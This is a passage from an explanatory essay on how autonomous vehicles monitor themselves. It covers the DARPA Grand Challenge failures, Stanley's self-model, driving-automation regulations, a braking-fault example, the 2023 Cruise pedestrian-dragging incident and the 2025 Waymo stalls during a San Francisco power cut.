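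A lunar rover would have more use for reasoning about itself on a long journey across the far side. Suppose its relay satellite fails with four days of sunlight left, one wheel is slipping and the nearest safe place to spend the night is either 6 kilometres back or 4 kilometres ahead over unknown ground. If it is programmed to turn back whenever it loses contact, it may run out of daylight. To choose well, it has to take into account how much energy it has, how fast it can travel with a bad wheel and how uncertain it is about the route. A designer could still write a program for this particular choice, and operators could make the choice themselves if the relay came back within a day.

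## What a self-driving car needs to know about itself

A lunar rover in trouble can usually stop and wait for its operators. A self-driving car can contact its operators in a fraction of a second, but at 50 kilometres an hour it travels about 14 metres every second, and stopping may be dangerous, for example on a railway crossing. The car therefore has to detect and respond to many of its own problems before anybody can help.

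### The race of March 2004

The DARPA contest that McCarthy presumably meant began at dawn on 13 March 2004. DARPA (2014) says 15 vehicles set out to cross 142 miles of desert between Barstow, California, and Primm, Nevada. Scientific American counts 13, because two teams withdrew just before the start. No vehicle got further than 7.4 miles. The Washington Times (2004) reported that eight failed to complete the first mile, and the causes included stuck brakes, broken axles, rollovers and faulty satellite navigation.

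Anderson and Perlis describe one entry that kept trying to drive through a fence it could not see. They argued that knowing it was supposed to move forward, and noticing that it wasn't, would have been the first step towards overcoming the problem. They did not name the vehicle, but it may have been Team Caltech's car, Bob, which went off course over a fence and wrapped barbed wire around its axle, according to Route Fifty's *Robot racers* (2004).

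Caltech's team leader, David van Gogh, told TechNewsWorld that Bob had left the track because it had no program for following a road. He planned to give the team's next car a front contact sensor that could detect barbed wire. Either a road-following program or such a sensor might have worked better against this fence than a check on progress, which can detect trouble only once the car has slowed down or stopped.

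Accounts of the other failures, including Popular Science's *DARPA's Debacle in the Desert* (2004) and StrategyPage's *Armor* (2004), suggest that such a check would have helped some vehicles much more than others:

| Vehicle | Miles | What stopped it | Likely benefit of a check on progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandstorm (Carnegie Mellon) | 7.4 | Stuck on a bank of earth, with its front wheels spinning and on fire | It could have stopped its wheels before they caught fire, but might still have been stuck |
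| Digital Auto Drive | 6.0 | A rock the size of a football | It could have reversed or used more power |
| Bob (Caltech) | 1.3 | Barbed wire | It might have backed away before the wire wound round its axle |
| SciAutonics I | 0.75 | Left the route and stood still for 90 minutes while its sensors searched for it | Some, but only if it had another way to look for the route |
| ENSCO | 0.2 | Rolled over at its first right-angle turn | None |

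SciAutonics I was already trying to solve its problem, so it needed more than the ability to detect it. Sandstorm's original mistake was also about the road. It misjudged a sharp bend by six inches, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *No team finishes DARPA's Grand Challenge, but look how far they've come*.

### What Stanley monitored

DARPA repeated the race in October 2005, and 5 of the 23 vehicles finished. Stanley, a modified Volkswagen from Stanford University, won in just under seven hours. In *Stanley*, Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues (2006) describe about 30 programs running at once, several of which dealt with the car itself.

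The self-driving car Stanley estimated its own state a hundred times a second, as a list of 15 numbers. Nine were its position, velocity and orientation, and the other six were the steady errors, or biases, in its accelerometers and gyroscopes. So Stanley had a running estimate of how wrong some of its sensors were, whereas the farm pump could only record whether to trust its gauge.

Stanley also changed its model of its own motion when it lost satellite positioning. Normally the model allowed for the car sliding in any direction. Without satellites, the model treated the car as moving only in the direction it was pointing, and Stanley calculated its position from its wheels and gyroscopes. In a test on a paved road, this estimate was only 1.7 metres off after 1.3 kilometres. During such a loss, the health monitor program limited the speed to 10 miles an hour to keep the estimate accurate.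 The software could also restart programs and sensors that had failed.

Stanley could mistake drivable ground for an obstacle if it slightly misjudged its own tilt. It looked for obstacles by comparing the heights of nearby points, which its lasers often measured at different moments. A tilt error of half a degree would make ground 25 metres away seem about 22 centimetres too high or too low, and a height difference of 15 centimetres was enough to count as an obstacle. In the team's test data, such errors made 12.6 per cent of the drivable ground look blocked. The team added a model of how Stanley's error about its own position grew over time. The longer the gap between two measurements, the greater the height difference had to be before Stanley treated it as an obstacle. With this model, which the team tuned using examples of human driving, false alarms fell to 0.002 per cent.

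During the race, the laser data stalled 17 times, for 0.3 to 1.1 seconds each time. Stanley then recorded the wrong times for its measurements, so it miscalculated where it had been when it took them and put obstacles on its map that did not exist. It swerved sharply around them four times and once drove briefly on a bank of earth.

These estimates were part of a self-model, because Stanley used them to choose its speed and path. Other parts of the self-model never changed, such as the path planner's limits on how hard the car could brake and how quickly it could steer. If the brakes had weakened halfway through the race, the planner would have kept choosing paths that required good brakes. Stanley also had no central program that could combine its knowledge of itself and reason about it.

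The race results do not show how much self-monitoring contributed to Stanley's win. Stanley slowed down because of missing satellite signals on only 0.6 per cent of the course, compared with 18.1 per cent for rough or steep ground. Testing probably mattered more. In December 2004, a person had to intervene about once a mile, but Stanley drove the last 418 miles before the qualifying event without a failure. The team also found that the radar software sometimes froze a computer, so they left the radar out of the race and Stanley did not have to detect the problem itself.

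Caltech's second car, Alice, also had software for managing its own faults. After about eight miles, the car ran off the course and hit a concrete barricade. Dozens of spectators were standing beyond the barricade, behind a flimsy fence. The Los Angeles Times (2005) reported that a remote kill switch stopped the car before it reached the fence.

### Permission to stop for fuel

AutoCar1, the imaginary car in McCarthy's slides, had to notice that its fuel was low and ask its passenger, John, for permission to stop. Today's cars have most of the abilities this requires. They can measure their fuel or charge, estimate how far it will take them and find somewhere to refuel or recharge. Many electric cars add charging stops to a route and let the driver remove them. A driverless taxi rarely needs to ask its passenger, because the company can charge it between trips.

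The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene used a similar example in an interview with Science Update. He suggested that a car that could monitor itself and use the information for any purpose would "care" about its fuel light, and might lower its consumption and stop at the next filling station. But an engineer can produce both responses with two fixed rules, so they are weak evidence that the car can use the information for any purpose.

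A refusal would be a better test. Suppose AutoCar1 has fuel for 25 kilometres, home is 30 kilometres away, and John refuses to stop for fuel. A car with a fixed rule might obey and run out. A better one would warn him that they won't get home. John might then reply that his daughter can meet them with a can of fuel at a village 20 kilometres away. To answer sensibly, the car would have to combine its range with a plan its designer hadn't considered. In 2004 this would have been very hard to build. Today a language model with access to the car's range and map could probably do it. The car can do its job without this ability, though, if it refuels on a reliable schedule.

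### What the rules require

Engineers and regulators take much of their vocabulary from J3016, a document published by the engineering association SAE International. The conditions a driving system is designed for are called its *operational design domain*, and can include places, weather and times of day. At Level 3 of J3016's automation scale, the system drives but a person must be ready to take over. At Level 4, the system must be able to reach a *minimal risk condition* without a person's help, usually by stopping somewhere reasonably safe. A Level 5 system could drive wherever and whenever a competent person could.

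Several laws use ideas from J3016, which is not itself a law. UN Regulation 157, which came into force in 2021, covers cars that keep their lane on motorways while the driver does something else. The system must detect its own failures and any approaching conditions it cannot handle, then signal the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, it must bring the car to a stop. A broader UN regulation, in draft by early 2026, is meant to cover cars without drivers as well.

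Technical rules that the European Union adopted in 2022 require a driverless vehicle to detect when it is leaving its operating conditions or has a serious fault, and to reach a minimal risk condition. After an accident, the vehicle must stop and may not resume normal driving until a human operator or its own checks confirm that this is safe.

As of early 2026, the United States had no equivalent federal standard, although Congress and the road safety agency, NHTSA, were working on national rules. NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes and oversees recalls. States set further conditions. Arizona, for example, requires a driverless car to be able to reach a minimal risk condition if its driving system fails.

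Where such laws apply, a driverless car needs self-monitoring for legal reasons as well as for safety. How much it needs depends on the conditions under which it may drive. A car that may drive only within one city can compare its position with a map. A car that may drive only when it can see at least 100 metres also has to measure how far it can see. Fog or a dirty lens can shorten its view. The car must slow down or stop in either case, but cleaning the lens helps only if dirt is the cause.

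Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues (2020) point out in *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* that a car's limits are uncertain because almost anything can happen on a public road. They conclude that a car has to estimate how close it is to its limits and how likely it is to cross them.

### A car with weak brakes

Nolte and colleagues also propose a taxonomy of what a car should represent about itself. They define its self-representation as a set of explicit internal models from which it can infer its own state and assess its possible actions. They discuss failed sensors in detail, but the same parts apply to a car that has lost half its braking force:

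| Part of the self-representation | What it contains | Effect of the brake fault |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | The car's dimensions | None |
| Dynamics | How the car moves, and its limits | Maximum braking falls from 8 to 4 metres per second squared |
| Capabilities | How well the car can perform each task | It gets a lower rating for stopping and for any task that depends on stopping |
| Architecture | How its hardware, software and functions depend on each other | One of two brake circuits has failed, so the car has no spare |
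| Non-functional requirements | For example, how quickly a controller must respond | None, although a late response would now be more dangerous |

Nolte and colleagues leave operating conditions off this list because they treat these as a separate kind of knowledge that affects the whole design. They also leave out the car's goals, which they count as part of its situation.

The fault matters because of its effect on stopping distance. If a car takes t seconds to react, travels at speed v and can brake at a rate a, it needs a distance of

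d = vt + v² / 2a

Suppose the car is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour and takes half a second to react. It needs 19 metres to stop with good brakes and 31 with weak ones. If a parked van limits its view to 20 metres, the car can safely pass at 50 kilometres an hour with good brakes but must slow to just under 39 with weak ones.

A fixed speed limit for cars with weak brakes would be too high behind the van or needlessly low on an open road. This supports a distinction that Nolte and colleagues make. The car first records what it is capable of, and only decides whether this is good enough when it considers a particular manoeuvre. They express the result as

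A_adm = A_env ∩ A_int

The car may take only the actions (A_adm) that both its surroundings (A_env) and its own condition (A_int) allow. In one example, a car that cannot see behind it may continue across a junction but should avoid braking hard, because somebody may be following closely. A second car that cannot see one of the roads into the junction has to stop.

The car must also be able to detect weak brakes. It could compare the braking it commanded with what it achieved, but a wet road can also cause a shortfall. One clue is that hard braking makes the wheels slip on a wet road, while wheels with weak brakes keep turning normally. Nolte and colleagues cite a proposal that cars occasionally perform test manoeuvres to check what they can still do. A car that found a fault could slow down and go for repair instead of waiting for the rain to stop.

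### A car that misjudged its own collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked but still hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour.

In the recall report it filed with NHTSA the following month, Cruise said the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and so tried to move the car out of traffic when it should have stayed where it was. The engineering firm Exponent, which investigated for Cruise, found that one of the car's cameras had the woman's legs in view the whole time, but that the software did not classify or track them after the impact.

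When the car detected a collision, it tried to reach a safer place, the fallback its designers had intended for many kinds of crash. But it chose that fallback based on a false belief about what had happened to its own body. Requiring a car to carry out a fallback is therefore inadequate unless the car can also determine whether it is safe to move.

The car apparently stopped dragging her because it detected that its wheels were turning at different speeds, as one was spinning against her leg. This simple check, much like the one Anderson and Perlis wanted, helped even though the car still had not recognised that a person was underneath it. But it came too late to prevent serious injuries.

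A better self-model might have prevented the second movement. The car detected a pedestrian just before the impact but could not account for where she was afterwards. It could have treated this gap as a reason to stay still and call for help. A designer could achieve the same result with a rule that, after a possible collision with a person, the car must not move until somebody has checked. This rule needs less self-knowledge, but the car must still recognise that it may have hit someone. The rule would also mean that more false alarms left the car stopped in the road, where it might block an ambulance.

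### Cars that waited for an answer

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 knocked out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at some of the affected junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

A few days later, Waymo said its cars were designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes sent staff a request to confirm the decision. According to the company, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many requests arrived at once that staff could not answer them all quickly, and some cars had to wait.

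Waymo's cars could recognise when to ask for help, which Bellman and colleagues considered the most important ability for medical devices, but the cars depended on a prompt reply. Suppose 20 people can each answer a request in 30 seconds, or 40 requests a minute in total. If cars send 100 requests a minute, the backlog grows by 60 a minute. After ten minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 15 minutes to answer.

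A car that knew how long an answer would take could compare the risk of waiting with the risk of crossing carefully, or pull over before reaching the junction. The waiting time would be a small but useful fact about the car's dependence on help. The company could also solve the problem centrally by hiring more staff or temporarily allowing cars to cross without confirmation.

Waymo's remedy was mainly to give its cars more information about the world. It announced an update that would give them information about power cuts so that they could cross intersections more decisively. If a car has information that the whole district has lost power, it can have more confidence in its interpretation of a dark traffic light.

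The stalled cars also show a problem with judging fallbacks one car at a time. Stopping at a junction may be reasonably safe for a single car, but it can obstruct the city's traffic if a hundred cars do it at different junctions. Each car would need some information about the rest of the fleet to account for this, or a central computer could coordinate them.

### Monitoring by a separate unit

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2021) mention a suggestion that fully autonomous cars would have to be self-aware. Driverless taxis already carry passengers without any public evidence that they have explicit self-awareness, though the December power cut showed that some still depend on people. It may be better for a separate, simpler unit to do much of a car's self-monitoring by watching the driving program.

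McCarthy meant the interrupt system in his notes for this kind of supervision, and one of his examples was a program driving a car. A modern safety unit can be simpler than the program it monitors. For example, it might check whether the car could stop within the range of its sensors, and apply the brakes if not.

Engineers can test such a unit much more thoroughly than a program that reasons about itself. Bellman and colleagues list the difficulty of giving guarantees among the main challenges for self-aware machines that act in the physical world. A separate unit can also keep working if the driving program crashes or reaches an absurd conclusion.

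But the unit may need a self-model too. If its formula assumes braking at 8 metres per second squared, it will let a car with weak brakes pass the parked van at 50, although the car needs 31 metres to stop and can see only 20. The designer could make the formula always assume weak brakes, but then every car would slow down for every parked van. To avoid both problems, the unit needs an up-to-date estimate of how strong the car's brakes are.

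The monitoring unit also needs its own evidence. Suppose a driving program makes a dangerous error on one trip in 1,000, and the monitor misses one in 100 of these errors. If the misses are independent of what caused the error, a dangerous error goes undetected on one trip in 100,000. But if a tenth of these errors come from a faulty camera that the monitor also relies on, and the monitor misses all of those, the rate rises to about one trip in 9,000. A separate unit that had received the same wrong classification of the Cruise collision would probably also have allowed the car to pull over.

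Nolte and colleagues consider a car with a spare for every part, which takes over when the original fails. Such a car would have much less reason to represent its own faults, but it would still have to monitor whether it was within its operating conditions. They think this design is unlikely, mainly because of its cost and the physical limits of sensors.

Nolte and colleagues also object to designs in which a separate supervisor can only switch between normal driving and a fallback. If a car on a motorway loses its view to the rear, such a supervisor can either let it drive on as normal or make it stop, which may be dangerous there. A car whose driving program takes the lost view into account can stay in its lane, avoid braking hard and leave at the next exit. However, such decisions can take seconds, and a brake or steering failure may require a much faster response. The researchers therefore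 want cars to adapt their driving to their own faults, but accept that cars may also need a separate fallback system.
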